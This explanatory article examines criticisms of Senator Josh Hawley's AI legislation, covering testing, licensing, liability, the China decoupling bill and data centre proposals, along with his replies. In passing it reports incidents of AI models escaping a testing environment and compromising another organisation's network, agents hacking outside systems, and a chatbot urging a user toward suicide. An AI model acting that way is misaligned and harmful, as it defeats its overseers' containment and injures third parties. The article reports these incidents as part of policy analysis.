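# Criticisms of Senator Josh Hawley's AI agenda and his replies

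## What has Hawley proposed on AI, and has any of it become law?

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was the state's attorney general before he entered the Senate in 2019. He made his name in technology policy by going after social media companies for what he saw as censorship of conservatives and for harm to children. Since turning to artificial intelligence in 2023, he has proposed bills that would have the federal government test the most advanced AI systems, make AI companies easier to sue, ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for minors, and cut American AI off from China. Most of the bills have a Democratic partner, usually Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, but none has become law.

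His critics include Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, along with industry groups, civil liberties organisations and policy analysts. Different critics argue that the bills would protect large companies from smaller rivals, slow innovation, restrict speech or achieve little.

A Senate bill starts in committee, where the chairman decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members debate, amend and vote on it. If they approve the bill, it goes on the Senate's calendar until the majority leader gives it time on the floor, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A quicker route is unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. Any bill that has not completed these steps lapses when the two-year Congress ends.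 The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Section 230 and preemption come up repeatedly in disputes over Hawley's bills. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services and their users from most liability for content that someone else supplied. Whether it covers a chatbot's output, which the company's own system composes, is unsettled. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, which matters here because states have passed AI laws while Congress has debated.

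### The proposals and where they stand

| Proposal | Date | Partners | What it would do | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Blumenthal (D) | Remove Section 230 protection from generative AI | Lapsed in January 2025; Cruz had blocked unanimous consent |
| Framework for AI legislation | September 2023 | Blumenthal | License advanced AI through an independent oversight body | An outline, not a bill |
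| China decoupling bill | January 2025 | None at introduction | Cut trade, investment and research ties with China in AI | In committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Blumenthal; Marsha Blackburn (R) from March 2026 | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI | In the Commerce Committee |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Richard Durbin (D) | Class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm | In committee |
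| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Blumenthal and 18 others | Ban AI companions for minors; require age verification | Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0; on the Senate calendar since 11 May 2026 |
| GRID Act | February 2026 | Blumenthal | Make data centres supply their own power and disclose their usage | In committee |
| Bill on rogue AI agents | About 1 October 2026 | Chris Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, when AI agents hack | Introduced |

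The list leaves out some smaller measures. In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue over the use of their copyrighted works and personal data in AI training. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) presented it as an answer to piracy by AI companies. Another bill would require companies to disclose layoffs caused by AI.

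Hawley announced the newest bill on 29 September 2026, a day before he chaired a hearing on AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that he and Murphy had introduced it by 1 October. Of the six bills in the table from the present Congress, only the GUARD Act has a committee vote on record.

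### His general case, and the charge that he is a Luddite

Hawley set out the philosophy behind the bills in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He attacked transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to transcend human limits. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he said, in passages his office published as *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). He made a theological argument, that human beings are "creatures—not gods", and an economic one. He granted that AI would bring productivity "like we've never seen", but objected that the gains would go to people who are already the most powerful in the world while millions of others lost their jobs. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.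 He also wanted enforceable technical standards to keep chatbots from harming minors.

By January 2026, Hawley had shifted his emphasis to AI's effects on households. In an interview for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he talked mostly about electricity bills and children, and said that conversations with parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots had convinced him that Congress must act. He expected AI companies to get "filthy rich" but doubted that children, parents and workers would be better off. He also made an openly political argument that Republicans should want to be the party that stands with working people on AI.

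Later in 2026 he made the same argument at a gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank close to Vice President J.D. Vance. Hours earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before release. Hawley told an audience of about 500, including several administration officials, that the Republican Party had to act against AI's disruption of the labour market. The Dispatch interpreted the speech as an implicit condemnation of Vance's closeness to Silicon Valley investors, though Hawley took care not to criticise Trump.

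James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks all this amounts to hostility to progress. In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) called the conference speech an "anti-AI screed" and compared it with a 2019 op-ed in which Hawley complained that American innovation had shrunk from the Moon landing to smartphones, and asked for a return to curing diseases and reaching the stars. Pethokoukis pointed out that American companies have since restored the country's ability to fly to space, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI models that may help with what Hawley said he wanted. He complained that Hawley had nevertheless used the conference speech to warn of a "caste system" in which genetically modified humans rule over the rest.

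This is a fair criticism of the speech, because the caste system is a very distant worry and none of the bills in the table deals with genetic modification. It is a weaker criticism of the agenda. Hawley had conceded the productivity gains. He and Pethokoukis disagree about whether those gains will reach ordinary workers without new law, and a list of inventions cannot settle that. Most of the bills would also let companies build AI, provided they submit to tests, pay for harm or keep certain products away from children. The proposals that come closest to stopping something outright are the break with China and, since November 2026, a pause on data centres. Hawley does not appear to have replied to Pethokoukis by name.

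Another suspicion is that Hawley's AI agenda serves his presidential ambitions. Axios described him as "a potential 2028 presidential contender" in January and again in March, in *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026), which judged his position one of the toughest on AI in Congress. This is reporters' framing more than an accusation, but it is plausible. It fits the gala speech and a remark by the Republican strategist Jason Roe that politicians who seize on the issue will probably reach voters outside their own parties, which Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed from Politico. However, Hawley was writing AI bills in 2023, well before the subject influenced many votes, and opposing the president's line is a risky way to court Republican primary voters. He could also be acting from both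 ambition and conviction, and neither motive affects whether a given bill would work.

### Are the bills symbolic?

Hawley has made eight AI proposals in a little over three years, and none has become law. That record could suggest that the bills are gestures, though no prominent critic seems to have said so explicitly. Most of his opponents treat the bills as dangerous, which presumes that they could pass. The charge is therefore an inference, but the lack of any enacted law makes it worth testing.

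All of Hawley's pending bills lapse in January, and someone will have to reintroduce them and take them through committee again. The AI LEAD Act will also lose its lead sponsor, since Durbin is retiring from the Senate. Republican leaders have shown little interest in advancing Hawley's bills. In September 2026, after warnings from AI company employees alarmed many members, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that was going to get a vote. Majority Leader John Thune was working on a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Trump called the danger a "hoax". At Hawley's hearing two weeks later, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead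 of China.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act was particularly unlucky, because the Senate sent it to the committee that Cruz chairs. When Blackburn, a member of that committee, signed on in March 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, unless industry opposition stopped it. In July the bill's latest recorded action was still its 2025 referral to the committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2938*. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

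Hawley's failure to enact AI legislation in this Congress is poor evidence about how serious he is, because nobody else has done better. Cruz had the chairmanship, and Thune and Klobuchar as partners, but his own AI bill had also stalled by late September. He said that any markup would have to wait for the session after the election and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A bipartisan House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also lacked the support to move. Only a few in every hundred bills introduced ever become law. A better test of Hawley's seriousness is whether he has done the dull work that passing a bill requires.

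Hawley has made a serious effort to pass the GUARD Act. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) has 19 co-sponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans, from Tom Cotton on the right to Peter Welch on the left. Cruz's rival chatbot bill had three, according to the Miami Herald. The Judiciary Committee approved Hawley's bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, after replacing the original text with an amended version. Hawley would have had less reason to accept a rewrite if he only wanted a talking point. Companies also don't usually bother to oppose purely symbolic bills, and Hawley told Fox News that the vote came despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". That is his own account, but the Miami Herald also found no industry support for the bill.

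Hawley demanded that Thune bring the bill to the floor at once and threatened to force the issue. It went onto the calendar on 11 May, and Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* page lists no step after that date. Durbin had predicted something like this at the markup, where he complained that large technology companies kept "stopping us cold in our tracks" once such bills reached the full Senate. Demanding a vote takes a senator little effort. Any senator can ask for unanimous consent at any time, and another can block the request by objecting, as Cruz did with the Section 230 bill in 2023. The committee vote is therefore better evidence of a serious effort than Hawley's demands, which could also be a performance.

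"Symbolic" seems wrong for the GUARD Act and premature for the bill with Murphy, which is two months old. It is most plausible for the China bill, which Hawley introduced alone and which has shown no sign of advancing in almost two years.

Hawley's clearest success was helping to defeat a moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Cruz tried to impose through the Republicans' large budget bill in 2025. The moratorium would have preempted state rules without setting a federal standard to replace them. Supporters said that companies could not work under fifty different sets of rules. Hawley was among the Republicans who openly opposed it, arguing that states should be free to protect their residents while Congress did nothing. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

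It is hard to say how much of that credit belongs to Hawley. Blackburn offered the amendment after a compromise between her and Cruz fell apart, and by the end even Cruz voted for it. Early Republican dissent probably mattered, since the budget bill needed almost every Republican vote, but the 98-vote margin does not show whose dissent mattered most. State AI laws stayed in force, though that may not last. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft Senate negotiators were discussing in September 2026 would again override state laws, this time in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

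The effect of the November 2026 elections on Hawley's position in the Senate is hard to predict. When Republicans lose the majority in January, he will lose his subcommittee chairmanship. But nearly all his partners on AI are Democrats, and before the vote Politico's reporters expected that he could help write AI legislation in 2027 whichever party won.

### The data centre moratorium

Hawley first responded to the defeat by urging Senate Republicans, in the second week of November, to legislate while they still could. His proposals included a national moratorium on data centres, a temporary legal halt to their construction, approval or expansion. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quoted Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, who agreed that AI companies should not pass the cost of new infrastructure on to ordinary electricity customers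 but called a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". He would rather make developers pay the added costs of generation and transmission.

That alternative is close to what Hawley proposed in February. The GRID Act would require data centres to have their own source of power, so that their demand does not raise other people's bills. In both the bill and the Axios interview, his stated complaint is the price of electricity, which is a much better reason to charge developers than to stop them. "Blunt" seems right, since a general halt would stop projects that bring their own power plants as well as those that strain the local grid. Its cost would depend on its length and exemptions. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has proposed a moratorium for his state that would lift for projects that do not raise utility bills or pollute. A similar national moratorium would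 meet part of Hasan's objection.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also have a moratorium bill, and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoriums. But Hasan argues that a coalition that wants accountability is not the same as one "prepared to halt construction nationally". The failure of a narrower bill by the Ohio Republican Jon Husted supports that view. It would have made technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need, and it failed in the Senate even though Trump said he would sign it. Hawley requested a complete halt with about six weeks of the majority left and a president who wants the data centres built, so it had almost no chance of passing and is the easiest of his proposals to call a gesture.

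## Would licensing, federal testing and a break with China hold back American AI?

Hawley's moratorium would delay AI data centres. Three of his other proposals would restrict the companies that develop AI: the 2023 licence, the 2025 testing programme and the break with China. The licence and the testing programme would burden quite different companies, though critics tend to treat them as one idea.

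### The 2023 licence

Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework in September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The version from Blumenthal's office would require a company to register with a new independent oversight body if it developed a sophisticated general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, or a model for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, the company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the framework as restricting work on such models to licensed companies, so a developer would need permission to build them as well as to sell them.

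The outline gave companies no computing threshold, no exemption for small firms and no deadline for a decision. IBM had already told the White House that July that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", and both IBM and Google preferred to leave AI regulation to existing agencies, according to Axios (2023). Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but still recommended a dedicated regulator to write and enforce standards, which would keep most of the framework except the licensing requirement.

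### The 2025 testing bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is much narrower. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system for use in commerce. An advanced system is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution.

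Covered developers would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over whatever it needs, which may include code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). A developer that did not comply could not sell the system, give outsiders access to it or release it, even as open source. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.

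The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which range from loss of human control to the erosion of "healthy labor markets". Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements, and update it every year. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

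The bill does not require a model to pass its tests before release. A developer that handed over its material and submitted to the tests could lawfully release a model that had done badly on all of them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" before release, and the libertarian magazine Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described "testing and approval before deployment", but the bill's text contains neither criteria nor an approval step.

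Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, nevertheless called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill's wording does not go that far, but it could work that way in practice, because it does not define what taking part involves and gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests. An official who wanted to hold back a model could keep asking for more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly argued that the department would get no formal regulatory power, but that the duty to supply information and the penalty would amount to a de facto regulatory scheme, "certain to morph" into an active one. "Certain" seems too strong, since Congress would have to pass another law first.

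Hawley defends the bill as a way to gather information. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025), he called it "common-sense testing and oversight" that would leave Congress and the public better informed about risks. That reasonably describes what the bill would do, but he does not appear to have answered the objection about open-ended delay.

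### Would the rules protect large companies?

Critics argue that licensing would entrench large AI companies because compliance costs would weigh more heavily on small ones. A licence takes lawyers, security staff and test engineers, and a small company needs nearly as many of them as a large one. OpenAI can spread that cost over a huge number of customers, while a start-up may decide not to launch. Licensing is also difficult for open-source projects because they are decentralised, and a licence probably needs a single party in control of the model. Axios reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to Meta's open model LLaMA as the early warning.

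Critics also say that large companies would help write the rules because they have most of the expertise. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues that agencies devoted to a single industry are the most likely to end up serving it, partly because neither the agency nor the established companies want new developments to disrupt them. Critics warn that the public would then get fewer competitors and slower progress, with no guarantee of more safety.

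Some of the best evidence that licensing would protect incumbents comes from OpenAI, which would benefit. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an agency to license work above a certain scale, but warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". However, IBM and Google opposed a licence, and large companies like them should have been keener on it if it reliably protected incumbents.

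The argument applies to some of Hawley's proposals more than others. A start-up that trained its own model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the testing bill, would have no obligations to the Department of Energy under that bill. The same start-up might well need a licence under the 2023 framework, because the only benchmark given was GPT-4, which small developers can now match. If it sold facial recognition, it would need a licence whatever its size.

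A laboratory above the threshold would have to give the department access to its code, data and weights, and might have to postpone a release. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, if a training chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A company that can spend that on one training run can also pay for a compliance team. The testing bill's direct costs would therefore fall on the same companies that, under the entrenchment argument, it would protect from competition.

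There are two exceptions. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it does not define "substantially". A ten-person company that retrains a large open-weight model and sells the result could have the same duties as the laboratory that built it. A new company that has just crossed the threshold might also suffer more from delay than its rivals, since it has no older products to sell while it waits. Exempting small modifiers and setting a time limit on tests would solve most of these problems. Hawley does not seem to have proposed either.

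The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross it, while better methods will let dangerous capabilities appear below it. Altman told the senators that a computing threshold was the easiest way to draw the line but would have to move, probably down as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do.

Thierer also objected to licensing on the grounds that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported. The testing bill does not create such a system, but the permanent plan would have to include proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. His worry about what might follow the bill is therefore fair, even if it exaggerates what a register of very large computing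 clusters would involve.

### Hawley's own warning about capture

Before he proposed a regulator, Hawley made the second half of the entrenchment argument himself. At a May 2023 hearing, he responded to the idea of a new agency by saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He said that had been the history for a hundred years, though this agency might be different. He preferred to let people sue, and asked, "Why don't we just make you liable in court?" Gary Marcus, a professor who testified alongside Altman, also warned of regulatory capture, because a heavy burden could "keep out the little players" while achieving nothing. Marcus still wanted safety reviews before wide release, and thought lawsuits were too slow to be enough on their own.

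Four months later, Hawley backed a framework centred on an independent oversight body. It responded to his earlier worry by proposing strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, with the stated aim of limiting capture and the revolving door between regulator and industry. The framework also raised the possibility of letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the new body, and it would have let injured people sue, so the regulator would not have been the only check if industry captured it.

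The testing bill has fewer protections and no conflict-of-interest rule. It calls for independent outside assessments, but only "to the extent feasible", and much of the testing would be classified, so outsiders would find it harder to spot a cosy relationship between the office and AI companies. However, companies have less reason to capture an office that cannot approve or reject anything, and the seven-year limit would force Congress to look at it again.

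The lack of funding is probably the bigger weakness. Blumenthal told the same hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies did not have enough funding and scientific expertise. Yet the bill he wrote with Hawley provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out. A department that cannot pay for its own experts will have to rely on the companies it is testing. The bill asks the Secretary to recommend extra resources, but only in the plan due after almost a year.

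This matters more now that companies are asking for rules. In September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements while working with other laboratories on "industry-led standards", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That same month, Hawley and Blumenthal sent a letter opposing industry-led evaluation. They argued that swarms of AI agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, Solender reported. In the letter, they make a good case against leaving testing to the companies, but they do not explain how an unfunded federal programme would stay independent of those companies.

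### The gaps that supporters see

Some of the bill's supporters think it would do too little. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, called the bill "an exciting step" but found two main gaps. The bill would not require disclosure before a company begins training a model or uses it internally, and the permanent plan would not have to cover how the United States could check on developers abroad.

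The text partly addresses the first complaint, because a person becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the department could arguably demand information at that stage. But developers would not have to announce that a run had begun, and officials cannot easily ask about a system they don't know exists. The ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

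Events in 2026 made this gap look serious. In July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's network, according to a group of senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A rule about release to outsiders would not have stopped this, because the models had not been released. Hawley and Blumenthal cite rogue agents as the reason to pass their bill, but its main sanction would not cover some of those incidents. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for examinations before both internal and external deployment. The coalition also asked for binding government safety standards (ARI, 2026), which the testing bill does not set. The bill also drops the standing duty to report harmful incidents that was proposed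 in 2023.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued that adequate tests do not exist yet and that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. It supported the rival House bill by Obernolte and Trahan for that reason. That bill would license private verifiers to develop the testing methods, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. If the science is that immature, Hawley's choice to gather data before setting a pass mark looks sensible, but his bill, unlike the House bill, has no way to stop a dangerous release.

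### The break with China

The China bill is far broader. Hawley introduced it in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) has three main prohibitions:

| Activity | What the bill would ban | Main penalties |
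|---|---|---|
| Trade, after 180 days | Importing AI technology or intellectual property from China, or exporting it there | Those of US export control law: for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Research | AI research in China, or with Chinese universities, companies or people working for them | Fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals; loss of federal contracts and grants |
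| Investment, after one year | Holding a stake in, or lending to, certain Chinese companies that work on AI | Those of US sanctions law |

Non-citizens who broke the research ban could also face deportation, because the bill would add the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies.

Most of the bill's problems come from its definitions. It counts any software as AI if it uses computation to "make or aid decisions" or "collect data or observations". The trade ban covers any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and intellectual property includes every copyrighted work. Read literally, the ban would cover a Chinese novel, since a company could train a model on it.

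An American engineer who downloaded DeepSeek's R1 seven months after the bill became law could face up to 20 years in prison, if the download counted as importation and the engineer knew it was illegal. The bill covers R1 because it is software that a Chinese company developed. A court would have to decide whether downloads count, since the bill does not define "importation", but a ban that covers intellectual property can hardly be confined to physical goods. Keeping a copy downloaded before the deadline would be legal, because the bill bans importing and not possession. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a copy from an American website that already hosted the model. Working with DeepSeek's staff to fix a fault in the model could also break the research ban. The bill contains no exception for research, personal use or publicly available software, though the Commerce Department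 might soften some of these restrictions when it writes the detailed regulations.

The most detailed criticism came from two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*. They pointed out that PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese organisations, as do many other tools that American companies use. The companies would struggle to prove that they had imported none of this code, they argued, and publishing code openly could count as an export as soon as someone in China downloaded it. Large corporations might be able to control access, but most start-ups and universities could not. Gupta and Reddie also doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce the bill.

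Two of Gupta and Reddie's points are weaker than they look. They found that 19 percent of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author while 10 percent of Chinese papers had an American one, and inferred that Americans seek out the collaboration more. But both percentages count the same joint papers, so the gap mainly shows that China published about twice as many papers overall. The bill's investment ban applies only to companies that also assist China's military-civil fusion strategy, help to develop surveillance or have a part in human rights abuses, but Gupta and Reddie treated it as a blanket ban. The 19 percent figure is still a good measure of how much American research the bill could disrupt, and the bill's definitions alone support their main charge that it is too broad.

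Hawley's defence was that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would eventually serve China against the United States. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he said that American economic superiority required "cutting China off from American ingenuity". This is a decent argument for restricting investment and exports of advanced chips, and for avoiding DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, but a poor one against the engineer, who could run a free model on an American computer without sending China any money or data. Hawley does not appear to have answered the criticism of the definitions.

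The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are only some months behind the strongest American systems. This gives Hawley more reason to worry about dependence on a rival, but it also means his remedy would do more harm. A start-up that lost access to these models would have to use a weaker open one or pay an American laboratory for a closed one. The entrenchment argument therefore applies better to the China bill than to the testing bill. The import ban would remove free competitors to the largest American AI companies, while users in other countries could keep using the Chinese models.

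### The race with China

The most common Republican objection to Hawley's domestic rules, which Scott and Ernst raised at his September hearing, is that they would let China take the lead in AI. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the testing bill with White House warnings that regulation could hurt American competition with China. Reason argued that compliance would take time and money that companies could otherwise spend on maintaining American dominance. In the post where he called AI danger a hoax, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping had just promised to do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI".

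China does regulate AI, whatever Xi promised. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence opinion. But those rules mostly concern political content, so Thierer may well be right to doubt that China would match American safety rules. America leads by only some months, so a long delay in Washington would matter.

A short delay for federal testing probably would not hold back American AI. Altman told the 2023 hearing that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. Companies move faster now, but a government test that ran alongside their own checks might add little delay. The bill could also hurt the American position by letting the department collect the weights of the country's best models without specific rules for protecting them. If Chinese spies stole the weights, the damage could be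 much worse than that from a late release.

Unpredictable rules may drive customers away more than strict ones do. The senators who described OpenAI's July incident mainly objected to case-by-case federal restrictions on American models, such as an order that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026. They argued that these restrictions gave buyers a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which can "appear cheaper, easier to access, and more predictable to deploy" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They wanted a clear public framework instead. Hawley's testing bill would improve on ad hoc orders by setting a public rule with a known threshold, but its open-ended requests and lack of a deadline would bring back some of the uncertainty.

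Hawley has mostly replied to the race argument by proposing restrictions on China. The 2023 framework combined domestic licensing with export controls, and the China bill extends that approach. He also rejects the idea that safety should give way to speed. When promoting the testing bill, he said that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". This states his priorities but does not answer the practical objection. He does not appear to have said how long a federal test should take, and the bill sets no limit, so nobody can estimate how much testing would reduce the American lead.

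## Would making AI companies easier to sue chill innovation and speech?

Three of Hawley's bills follow the approach he preferred at the May 2023 hearing, which was to let people sue. None would require a licence or test, or create a new agency. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed a defence that AI companies might raise. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI, and his bill with Murphy would extend hacking law to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Critics fear that companies would respond to the threat of lawsuits by holding back useful products and suppressing lawful speech.

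### The Section 230 bill

The 2023 bill would have added an exception to Section 230 for any civil claim or criminal charge that involved an online service's "use or provision" of generative AI. A plaintiff would still have had to prove defamation, negligence or another wrong already recognized in law, but the company could not have used Section 230 to end the case early. *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, described the exception as a clarification of the law.

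Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 ever gave chatbots immunity. The law does not protect anyone who helped create the content, even in part. ChatGPT composes its own sentences, so OpenAI looks like at least a part-author. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not protect generative AI. The argument for immunity is that a chatbot responds to a user's prompt by recombining what other people wrote, somewhat as a search engine shows extracts from web pages. This argument is more convincing when a chatbot summarises a page than when it invents an accusation. Hawley told the Senate that he had asked every company testifying before the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered AI, and "they all said no", according to the Congressional Record (2023).

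If the companies were right, the bill would have changed little for chatbots and might have mattered more to other websites. Suppose a small forum for homeowners offers a button that uses a language model to tidy up posts. A user writes that a local roofer stole a deposit, uses the button to correct the grammar, and publishes the result. The accusation is false, and the roofer sues the forum. Under Section 230, the forum could probably get the case dismissed quickly because the accusation came from the user, whom the roofer could still sue. Under Hawley's bill, the roofer could argue that the claim involved the forum's provision of generative AI. Since the software added nothing defamatory, the forum might still win, but only after litigation that a small site can't afford.

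The forum would have a better defence if the user had edited the post in ChatGPT and pasted it in, since the bill covered only AI that the service used or provided. But many websites now have AI tools built in. In December 2023, a coalition organised by TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned Senate leaders that the bill would expose services to lawsuits over their users' speech even when AI had played little part in it. The warning seems right, and Hawley could have fixed the problem by limiting the exception to cases in which the AI itself contributed the unlawful content.

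### The exchange with Cruz

Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill on 13 December 2023. He argued that technology companies had a protection no other industry had, and that parents should be able to sue them just as they could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder. He described a Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife, and a user who killed himself after a chatbot asked why he had not done it sooner. He said the bill contained no regulation or new standards, and would let parents be heard in court whether they won or lost.

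Cruz shared Hawley's anger at the companies but objected to the bill. He complained first that it had had no committee debate, testimony or markup. He contrasted it with an earlier bill against online sex trafficking, which narrowed Section 230 after long debate and passed the Senate with only two votes against. He also feared that repealing large parts of Section 230 would increase censorship. He worried about investment too, saying that American AI start-ups had attracted more than $38 billion that year, over twice the total for the rest of the world and more than 14 times the Chinese figure.

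Hawley then recalled Cruz once saying in committee that it might be best to let people take technology companies to court rather than find a thousand ways to regulate them, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz called it a good question and said he was still "quite open to using exposure to liability", but only in a targeted way. He did not think it prudent to start "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company over AI. Hawley replied that treating the companies like any other business was a good target to start with.

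Cruz's investment figures are weak evidence because they show that America was ahead, but not that legal immunity put it there. If the companies' answers to Hawley were truthful, investors had put in $38 billion while the companies expected no help from Section 230. The fear of censorship is more convincing, because a forum that could be sued over any AI-edited post would have good reason to delete accusations that might be true. The procedural complaint was also fair, since senators could have dealt with the forum problem in a markup.

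However, Cruz may block a bill even after it has gone through committee. On 30 September 2026, he blocked Blackburn's NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right over their own voice and likeness. The bill would also require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Cruz had voted for it in committee that summer but now said he still had free speech concerns, including the risk to satire, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on Politico. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, protested that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz's preference for narrow measures still looks genuine, since he wrote a law, enacted in this Congress, that makes it a crime to publish sexually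 explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated.

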